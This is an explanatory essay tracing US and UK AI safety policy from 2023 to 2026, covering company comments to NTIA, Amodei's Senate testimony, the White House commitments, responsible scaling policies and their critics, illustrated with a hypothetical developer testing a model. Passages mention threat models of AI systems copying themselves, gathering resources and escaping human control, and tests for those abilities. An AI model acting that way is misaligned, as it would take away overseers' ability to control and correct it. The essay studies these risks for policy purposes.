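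Testing all models against a risk threshold would catch these cases, but only once the threshold existed. Until then, the government would choose which models to examine largely by the compute used to train them, and Anthropic set no end date for this. A cutoff that expired, or that regulators had to review every year, would have fitted Anthropic's argument better.

Anthropic also opposed any law requiring interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can understand. Its objection carries some weight because it was a leader in interpretability research. It wrote that no developer could comply and that nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability, but allowed that such a requirement might be reasonable later for models above a certain level of capability.

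Anthropic objected to making developers solely liable for all harm, because they cannot predict or control every use of a general-purpose model. It wanted liability to be shared, and Altman told senators much the same ten days later. But Anthropic also wrote that carefully tailored liability could punish companies that fail to test their models adequately or to disclose the risks. Under such a rule, Northgate would have a much weaker defense in court if it had hidden the six successful volunteers.

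Finally, Anthropic warned policymakers against static standards. It wanted auditors and labs, for now, to treat the search for a model's hidden abilities as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise". There is a good case for this, since a test written into law in 2023 might have been useless by 2025. But an auditor who has spent months as the company's research partner may find it hard to fail its model, and Anthropic's rule for halting a release would depend on somebody being willing to do that.

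### Google: advice from NIST, rules from existing regulators

Google disagreed with OpenAI about who should oversee AI. The main passage of its comment appears in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), a copy of a CNBC story. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and supported a "hub-and-spoke approach", with a central agency such as NIST as the hub and industry regulators as the spokes. It argued that regulators in fields such as finance and health care already understood the problems AI would raise there, and that a new agency would write general rules that could not adapt to such different settings.

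If a bank used Heron to help decide who gets a loan, NIST would advise on how to test the system for errors and bias. The banking regulator would then decide how much error was acceptable and penalize the bank if it broke the rules. A hospital using Heron to summarize patient records would answer to a health regulator, which would focus on different mistakes. This is sensible, and the government would not have to build a large new agency.

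Google's plan would help much less against the attack on the water supply. The attacker does not answer to any industry regulator. The agency that oversees water utilities could order them to improve their defenses, but it would have no obvious power over Northgate. NIST could publish an excellent test for dangerous hacking ability, but it has no power to stop Northgate from releasing a model that fails. The plan, at least as CNBC quoted it, covered the uses of AI in each industry but did not say who would decide whether a general-purpose model was safe to release.

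Google also suggested in its 33-page comment that the companies deploying high-risk systems provide documentation and undergo independent risk assessments, Torres reports in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. For the loan system, the bank would carry the main burden. Google also did not want new rules to hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, which all use AI. It had many more AI products to protect than OpenAI did, so it had more to fear from a broad new agency.

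Despite Google's opposition, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models. But he wanted the government to look at AI more broadly and thought NIST was already well placed to lead.

Google also had unlikely allies, who disagreed with each other about certification. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted every system certified before deployment, but thought existing agencies should do it, depending on the system's purpose. The free-market R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* backed the company because the institute feared a costly certification process that would presume new tools harmful until proven safe.

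*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2023), submitted for a consumer advocacy group, supports both arrangements. Industry regulators would deal with immediate harms while a new central AI regulator built up expertise and monitored the whole field. This seems better, because a central regulator with legal powers could deal with Northgate while the banking regulator dealt with the bank.

### What NTIA took up

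NTIA published its report, with Ellen Goodman as principal author, on 27 March 2024. The strongest of its eight recommendations was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI as needed, in some cases before release. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, compared these to financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

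The recommendation was close to Anthropic's call for mandatory outside red teaming, which Goodman cited. She also cited Anthropic's warning that the skilled testers worked inside the labs, and proposed federal support to train more of them. But NTIA defined high risk as a danger to people's rights or safety, judged largely by how and where somebody uses a system, so software that screens job applicants could count as high risk as easily as a frontier model. NTIA's proposed registries would list high-risk deployments, incidents and audits, whereas Anthropic wanted to record training runs before they began.

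Goodman cited Google's hub-and-spoke model in support of combining industry regulators with a central source of expertise. NTIA recommended stronger central capacity "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies", without deciding between Google's and OpenAI's positions on a new agency. Goodman noted both the support for licensing and the fear that it would protect established companies, and concluded that the government would have to balance the two.

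NTIA answered some of OpenAI's questions about audits by proposing guidelines and possible certification for auditors. Goodman also wanted the government to learn to evaluate systems itself so that it could check private auditors' work. She wrote that companies' assessments of their own systems were unlikely to be enough.

Goodman overstated one of OpenAI's positions by listing the company among those who thought voluntary commitments would suffice for matters such as testing before deployment. OpenAI had written only that it saw a role for such commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented", and elsewhere in the report Goodman cited its support for licences. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI had recommended voluntary commitments for now and licences later, so people on either side of the argument could quote it.

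Some critics of the report thought the companies' own policies were good enough. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that American businesses should hire AI developers instead of more auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. Voluntary frameworks do adapt faster, but a company can also change its framework to suit its launch schedule, and an outside audit would make that harder to hide.

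None of the recommendations was binding, and some agencies would have needed new legal powers to carry them out. Anthropic had called NIST a natural home for work on evaluations, so it had already got part of what it wanted when the government set up the US AI Safety Institute there in February 2024. NTIA had also moved on to the risks of open-source models, and comments on that subject were due the day the report came out (Axios, 2024).

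### From antitrust guidance to a lawsuit

Anthropic had also asked regulators to explain how far antitrust law allowed AI developers to coordinate on safety standards. It thought sensible coordination was possible. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Few lawyers would object if two rival developers agreed on a good way to test models for hacking ability. But if they also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, customers would lose a product they might have bought, and the agreement would start to look like a cartel.

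By September 2026, leaders of several of the largest labs had publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which was more than Anthropic had requested in 2023. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

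The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Rival executives can publicly favor the same policy without agreeing to anything, and US law gives companies considerable protection when they lobby together for legislation. A private pact to delay new models would be much riskier. The shared limits on AI that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would require some kind of agreement among developers, and the companies might have to defend it in court unless a government ordered or approved it.

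In *AI & Antitrust*, published the same month, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which Anthropic had asked for in June 2023.

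## July 2023: Anthropic asks the Senate for mandatory tests before release

On 25 July 2023, six weeks after Anthropic answered the Commerce Department, Amodei asked the Senate to require new AI models to pass safety tests before release. He testified before the same subcommittee that had heard from Altman in May. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Both professors wanted stricter rules than Amodei did.

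Amodei described Anthropic's current practices and some voluntary commitments it had made at the White House four days earlier. He did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published eight weeks later.

### Three kinds of risk

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when models might know enough science and engineering for people to misuse them on a large scale. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity as a whole.

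Amodei spent most of his statement on medium-term risks. He thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real but too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested working on nearer dangers as practice. That practice may not carry over completely, because a filter that keeps people from getting dangerous advice doesn't stop a model that acts on its own.

Amodei based his forecast on the pace of progress. He wrote that a rough measure of a system's power is the number of chips used to train it multiplied by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, which compounds to 32 to 400 times after two years and about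 180 to 8,000 times after three.

Even the bottom of that range supports his advice to write policy for the models of 2025 or 2026. But nobody could calculate from such a factor how skilled a model would be at biology, so Amodei also relied on a study. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts examining whether models could supply the specialized knowledge that a biological attack requires and that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years.

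The written forecast was that this would happen if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. Amodei left out that condition when he spoke, which made the prediction sound more certain. The senators also had little way to check it, because he described the study only in outline. He had a good reason, since details could help an attacker, and he offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more.

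Amodei defended building AI despite the severe dangers he described, arguing that the benefits could be profound, that stopping in the United States would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI. The last argument serves the interests of a company that sells powerful AI, but Anthropic could hardly have run its biology study without an advanced model to test.

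### Chips, tests and measurement

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He argued that this would let the United States impose safety rules on its own companies without losing its lead.

Senator Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. Amodei called Taiwan a hot spot and said that moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, when some of the dangers were only two or three years away. On that timetable, most of the new factories would open too late to help with those dangers, but companies could start protecting their models immediately.

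His second recommendation was the pass-or-fail testing regime. Tests for national security risks would come first, but others could cover bias, child safety, copyright or the ability to escape human control. In his spoken statement, he added that outside parties and government security experts should run some of the tests.

He also wanted tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that a developer could find and deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. Suppose Northgate tests Heron halfway through training and again at three-quarters. Two volunteers succeed the first time and four the second. Northgate has good reason to expect that the finished model will exceed its alarm level of five, and can strengthen its security before that model exists. A single test just before launch would come too late for this, because a thief could steal the finished model before its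 release. Amodei did not say whether a developer whose model failed at a checkpoint would have to stop training.

He did write that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Ideally, he added, companies would race to be the first able to deploy the next models safely. He did not mention the slowdown in his spoken statement, but it was still striking for a chief executive to tell Congress this in writing. A slowdown required by law would hurt Anthropic less than a voluntary one, because its American competitors would have to slow down too.

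Third, Amodei recommended public funding for the science of measurement. He suggested that NIST oversee testing because its mandate is measurement and evaluation. He also supported the proposed National AI Research Resource, which could fund testing research that did not depend on companies.

As under Google's plan in June, NIST could have designed the tests but could not have kept a failing model off the market. At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked Amodei for his main recommendation. Amodei said he was open to a new agency or to wider powers for existing ones, as long as Congress acted fast. An agency that could block a release would in effect have been a licensing body, although Amodei did not call it that.

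### The White House commitments

On 21 July, President Biden had announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- red team their models, using their own staff and outsiders;
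- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who find weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released. They therefore did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched in the United States that month.

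Blumenthal praised the commitments as a first step but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He noted, fairly, that on several of the most serious issues, the companies had promised only to give attention to the problem. They said their red teaming would "give significant attention" to biological and chemical risks, hacking and self-replication. Northgate could keep that promise by running its volunteer experiment, and could still release Heron the day after counting seven successes. It would also have to publish a report on its safety tests, but it could withhold any results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

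Other commitments were more definite. For example, the companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to employees whose jobs required it. But the document included no penalty for breaking any of the commitments. The White House called them a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

Amodei wrote that legislation could go further by mandating the tests for all models and requiring models to pass them before deployment. "All models" was probably too broad, and he may have meant all companies' models, since elsewhere he spoke of testing "new and more powerful" ones. He gave the senators no cutoff for which models to test, though in June Anthropic had suggested one for audits.

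### Licences, recalls and proof of safety

Bengio and Russell wanted to put more of the burden on developers. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models above a set amount of training compute, and independent audits. He wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe" and to use criminal law against dangerous ones. He expected any regulation to be imperfect, so he also wanted several secure laboratories, under international oversight, to develop defenses against AI that had escaped control.

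Russell supported licensing too. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) sets out his main principle, that a provider must show that its system meets safety criteria before selling it. If a provider could not meet the criteria, he wrote, "so be it". He pointed out that governments already apply the same principle to aircraft, medicines and sandwiches.

| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
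|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Tests at checkpoints | Licences, registration and safety documentation | Licensed providers, possibly registration of large training runs |
| Before release | Model must pass safety tests | Independent audits; no powerful system without convincing evidence of safety | Provider must show that the system meets safety criteria |
| After release | Recall if the tests prove wrong | Continued monitoring and documentation | Recall, possibly with fines |
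| Who enforces | NIST suggested, but open to others | One national agency, with international bodies | New national agency |

The difference between passing tests and proving safety matters most when a test misses something. If testers look for hacking ability and find none, Heron has passed. Under Bengio's standard, Northgate would also need convincing evidence that the tests had not missed a danger. Such evidence may not have existed for any model in 2023. Bengio wrote that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, so a strict version of his rule could have stopped frontier development for years.

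Russell also wrote that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore started with behavior that anyone could recognize as unacceptable. He proposed that providers be required to withdraw from the market any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed a real person. Providers would also need a reliable way to shut a system down.

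Recall has an advantage over advance testing because a regulator can wait for a violation instead of predicting it. Russell also expected recalls to change research. A company that could not sell its model until it fixed the fault might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to learn how the model worked. He told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI development, and saw recalls as a way to direct more of that money toward safety.

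But a recall would come too late to prevent a biological attack, the danger Amodei stressed. Russell's defamation rule also risked being too strict. Chatbots in 2023 regularly invented accusations against real people, so a regulator who enforced the rule literally might have had to withdraw every leading model. Russell thought the difficulty of preventing false accusations was no excuse, but a regulator would probably have needed to set a limit on how often a model could make them.

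### Amodei under questioning

Amodei accepted the idea of recalls. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he expected that testers would wrongly judge a system safe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. He also supported a duty to report AI incidents, as airlines report accidents, and did not think it would hold back innovation. Blumenthal proposed letting injured people sue AI companies and noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding.

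Amodei was more cautious about fixed requirements for testers. Blumenthal noted that Anthropic had used biosecurity experts while another company had apparently used graduate students for the same work, and asked whether the law should set qualifications. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise but declined to criticize other companies. He thought it more important that regulators be able to change a test once they learned it did not work.

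He thought that open models, whose weights anyone can download, had so far posed relatively limited risks, and that small and medium ones might do more good than harm, but he worried about the largest future ones. A company that hosts its own model can change it or cut off a user who misuses it, but it can't do either with copies that other people have downloaded. Anthropic sold access to a closed model, so stricter rules for open competitors would have helped its business. The argument about losing control is still sound, and Bengio, who had long championed open-source software, made much the same one.

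Hawley pressed Amodei hardest about Google. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. He did not remember the exact stake and said he would need to follow up. The published record of the hearing contains no written answers from him.

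Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said Google was not doing so at the time, and that he could not speak about the future. Hawley worried that a persuasive chatbot would help Google hold people's attention and sell them things. When Amodei replied that Anthropic trained its models to follow ethical principles, Hawley said that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

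Amodei never really answered that objection, and his testing plan does not address it. Claude could pass every test for biological risk, hacking and bias and still make Google more powerful. Congress would have needed competition or consumer law to prevent that. Hawley's questions also gave the senators a reason to want testers who did not depend on Anthropic or its investors.

### Can an immature science set a pass mark?

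Amodei wanted AI models to have to pass safety tests before release, although he called the science behind such tests immature. He acknowledged that the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks.

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer by chance. Northgate will sell Heron if no more than two of thirty volunteers succeed with the safeguards in place. Suppose that 15 percent of such people could really succeed, or four or five in an average group of thirty. The probability that two or fewer succeed is the sum of the probabilities of none, one and two:

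0.008 + 0.040 + 0.103 ≈ 0.15

Heron therefore has about a 15 percent chance of passing when it should fail. If Northgate can run the test three times without changing anything, Heron's chance of passing at least once rises to about 39 percent. A law could lower these chances by requiring more volunteers and limiting retakes.

A test that checks for the wrong thing is harder to fix. Amodei said developers could not easily find everything bad a model might do without releasing it widely, which creates the risk. Volunteers working for a weekend may miss a method that a determined attacker would find in six months.

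Amodei compared AI regulators to people judging aircraft a few years after the invention of flight. He wanted a system that would automatically take in new knowledge about AI's dangers, just as aviation rules should take in new knowledge about what makes planes crash. The comparison supports his case for adaptable tests, but aviation regulators learned a great deal from crashes. Amodei wanted to prevent even the first AI-assisted biological attack, so AI regulators would have had far fewer failures to study.

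Amodei came closest to a solution when he told Hawley that testing could start with one danger and become a "scaffolding" for others. Congress could have required tests and confidential reports immediately, then added a pass mark for each danger once a reliable test existed, but Amodei did not propose this. He also did not say what should happen when a result was unclear, which may be most of the time in an immature science. Under Russell's principle, the model would stay off the market because the provider had not shown that it was safe, whereas a regulator who had to prove danger would allow its release.

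By October 2024, Anthropic was asking for a weaker law. Its own policy, the RSP, later moved away from pass-or-fail judgments too. The version adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on deciding whether a model had a dangerous capability and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

### The biological forecast in 2025 and 2026

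Amodei's estimate of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards against such help, but released it with them. Amodei's testimony had left open what a developer should do when test results were unclear, as they were here.

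Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. A similar experiment in 2023 with the models of that time had found no statistically significant difference.

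Someone with a written plan is still far from having a weapon. Anthropic's 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped, but eight participants were too few to settle the question.

By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, though it expressed some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards in place.

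Amodei was about right on the timing. The results do not show that models could supply "all the missing pieces", which is a much stronger claim than saying they could give meaningful help. The absence of an attack would not prove him wrong, because he assumed in his written forecast that there would be no adequate guardrails, and Anthropic had added some.

Anthropic was also largely assessing its own chief executive's prediction. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had tested its models before release, and the company wrote in 2025 that it had benefited immensely from their insights, but it did not report their findings. Those tests were still voluntary two years after Amodei asked Congress to make testing compulsory. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third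 parties, run more trials with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

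## Autumn 2023: the first frameworks are offered as prototypes for law

Between Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 and the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework, and Anthropic began telling governments that its policy could serve as a prototype for regulation. The British government helped make these frameworks public by asking AI companies for their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

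### The British request

In September, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and a seventh, Inflection, joined them late. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, which ranged from the security of model weights to labels for AI-generated content.

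The area closest to a safety framework was "responsible capability scaling". The government wanted each developer to say in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause.

On the same day, the government published its own guidance, which recommended 42 practices. It said these were not mandatory and left companies to judge which ones applied to them. The request had no legal force either, but the public would now be able to see if a company had nothing to say about pausing.

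### Three replies

Anthropic had the easiest task because its RSP was already public. It had answered the government in a letter of 5 October, which it later put online as *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic wrote that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems so that they could keep scaling. A developer gains from finishing its safeguards first only if its rivals have also promised to wait for theirs, and in October 2023 none of the others had published such a promise.

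OpenAI was still writing its framework. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team under Mądry to develop the framework and called it a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which OpenAI soon renamed the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI avoided Anthropic's term, "Responsible Scaling Policy", because a model's capabilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. The difference was mostly in the name, since Anthropic also counted better algorithms as scaling.

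OpenAI did have a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, which was probably the safety board Altman had described to senators in June. Either company needed the board's approval to release a model above a capability threshold that OpenAI did not specify. The board had no say in whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

OpenAI also reported the result of the autonomy test that Altman had left out of his Senate statement. The Alignment Research Center had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. In a separate test on weapons of mass destruction, red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research without loss of accuracy, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to produce a weapon.

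Google DeepMind (2023) mostly described how it already reviewed models. A council of its senior leaders had met regularly for more than five years and recommended whether projects should go ahead. The company tested its current language models for content safety, fairness and inclusion, and was still developing dangerous-capability evaluations.

Google DeepMind was only exploring a framework. Under its early design, the company would assign a model to a risk category before training it, by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models and leaving some margin for error. The safeguards for that category would apply by default, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee. Northgate adds safeguards to Heron only after a test indicates a risk. Under Google DeepMind's design, Heron would start with the safeguards, and Northgate would need evidence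 to remove them.

### What the first RSP required

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model, at safety level 2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities, but they are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker or add little to what a search engine can find. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

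These definitions are stricter than they look. Anthropic had to count any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1 percent of the training cost, and that amount is enough to remove a model's refusals. It also could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, because the comparison excluded other companies' language models.

Before training a level 3 model further, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, it had to let world-class experts attack the safeguards, probably for dozens of hours on each danger. The experts had to fail to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

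Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model at the threshold would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model should therefore not go from below the threshold to dangerous between two tests.

Suppose Northgate adopts these numbers and Heron only just avoids the alarm at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the algorithms stay the same, the next test and the danger level are at:

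next test: 4 × (2 × 10^25) = 8 × 10^25 FLOP

danger level: 6 × (2 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The alarm sounds at the next test, with a third of Heron's longer training run left. But the buffer works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with compute. Amodei warned at Bletchley Park that it is very difficult to predict when AI will acquire a specific skill. A skill that appeared suddenly could get past the whole buffer.

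If a model reached the test's warning threshold before the required security was in place, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too cautious, wrote a better one and updated the policy. Anthropic's board had to approve any update, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic had to lock down access to the model's weights and consider deleting them.

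The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions substantially in an emergency, but only in consultation with governments. One example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Amodei's case for a prototype

In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A safety inspector could not list every such power beforehand and would need to check often and have a plan for whatever turned up. Amodei described the RSP as an if-then plan of this kind. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place.

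He made one of the safeguards sound stricter than it was. He said a level 3 model on the market must "never" produce information that increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction, even when experts tried to extract it. He expected this to require research breakthroughs. The written policy ruled out only help that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

Amodei said RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law word for word, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He wanted companies to try out such policies and improve on one another's. Governments could then turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes, with accountability and oversight.

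Legislators can learn a good deal from a trial of this sort about how much a rule burdens a company. Amodei had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the RSP for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. Anthropic had also written the policy's requirements into its product plans, so that a missed security deadline could delay a launch. But a law also has to be enforceable against companies that look for a way around it, and legislators would learn little about that from Anthropic, which wanted its policy to work.

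Amodei also gave no date for when legislation should follow. Governments that waited for several companies to write, test and revise their policies could easily use up the two to three years in his July forecast about biological attacks. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published a year later, contains almost the same sentence about prototypes.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

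Anthropic had based the RSP on an idea that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, was developing with the center's evaluation team. That autumn, people who worked on AI safety argued about whether the idea would lead to better laws. Supporters thought companies could start with imperfect policies and make them more concrete, and governments could eventually enforce them. Some critics called the policies safety-washing, because a company could use a vague policy to look careful while it kept building AI.

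People on both sides joined the discussion of *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (Soares and Gray, 2023). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that any technical progress toward AI smarter than people carried an unacceptable risk. He welcomed companies naming conditions for a pause, but he wanted to reverse the default, so that developers would stay where they were unless they could point to conditions, stated in advance, that made it necessary to go further.

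One commenter worried that if governments based regulation on RSPs, they might let companies keep scaling until auditors could show clear signs of danger and prove that the safeguards were insufficient. In July, Russell had asked the Senate to put the burden of proof on developers instead. A defender of the RSP agreed that the burden should probably fall on the developer, but said a company might need to build a larger model to get the evidence that building it was safe.

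A regulator could partly avoid that difficulty by approving training in stages, at checkpoints like those Amodei had proposed in July. The RSP placed more of the burden of proof on the developer as the danger grew. At level 2, Anthropic could carry on if it looked for danger and found none. At level 3, it could release a model only if experts failed to break the safeguards. Amodei expected level 4 to require an "affirmative case" that the model was safe, based on a detailed understanding of its inner workings.

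Anthropic had not written the rules for level 4. It had promised only to define the level before training a level 3 model, and the RSP's defender called that part "an IOU". A legislator who copied the finished parts of the policy in 2023 would have left out the standard the critics cared about most.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the RSP would ever make Anthropic pause. Habryka, a critic, pointed out that Anthropic was confident it could put the required security in place, so the policy did not really specify when the company would stop. The defender answered that this was intended, because a company with its safeguards ready in time does not need to pause. A prediction market then gave a 35 percent chance that Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month.

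*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a later review, said that Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly because the policy did not strictly require a pause. This slightly overstates the case against version 1, which did require a pause if evaluations showed that a model had reached the warning threshold before the required security was ready. But Anthropic decided whether the security was ready, and its board could change the policy.

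### How reviewers marked the companies

Within days of the companies' replies, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) compared them with the government's 42 recommendations. Fifteen researchers took part. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

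| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | No published scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights and monitoring of misuse |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI were about one point apart, which is too little to rank them. Anthropic's lead of about six points over Google DeepMind means more, but the method gave a promise to pause training no more weight than any other practice. Anthropic lost points mostly because it seemed to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data. The reviewers scored what the companies wrote and had no way to check whether the companies did it.

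Soares graded the policies on whether they were good enough to prevent a disaster, and gave every company an F. Matthew Gray, who contributed to the same post, noted that there was little to evaluate unless a company argued with the question or gave an obviously bad answer. Soares suggested that governments appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company, so that nobody had to rely on the companies' own claims.

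In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a closer study of the RSP. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) praised Anthropic's commitment to pause but called its risk thresholds too high. Anthropic's early idea for level 4 included models that had become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling* interpreted this to mean that AI would add about as much risk as already existed without it.

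Research had put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year. Regulators and industries elsewhere tolerate a maximum risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. Anthropic would have moved a model to level 4 at a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times higher than even the most lenient of these limits. Anthropic did not plan to accept that risk, because level 4 would bring stronger safeguards, but it might not have applied them until the danger was already very high.

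Anderson-Samways and colleagues also found that the RSP contained almost nothing about telling governments when a model crossed a threshold. They wanted outsiders to verify all test results starting at level 3, whereas Anthropic had left this until level 4. These gaps did not stop the RSP from working inside Anthropic, since a company can run its own policy without a regulator. But a law based on the RSP would need to fill them, because a regulator has to be told about a failed test before it can act.

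### The Senate's closed forums

In Washington, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed AI Insight Forums because he thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. The first was on 13 September, six days before Anthropic published the RSP. Altman attended for OpenAI, Jack Clark for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google, according to news accounts collected in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*.

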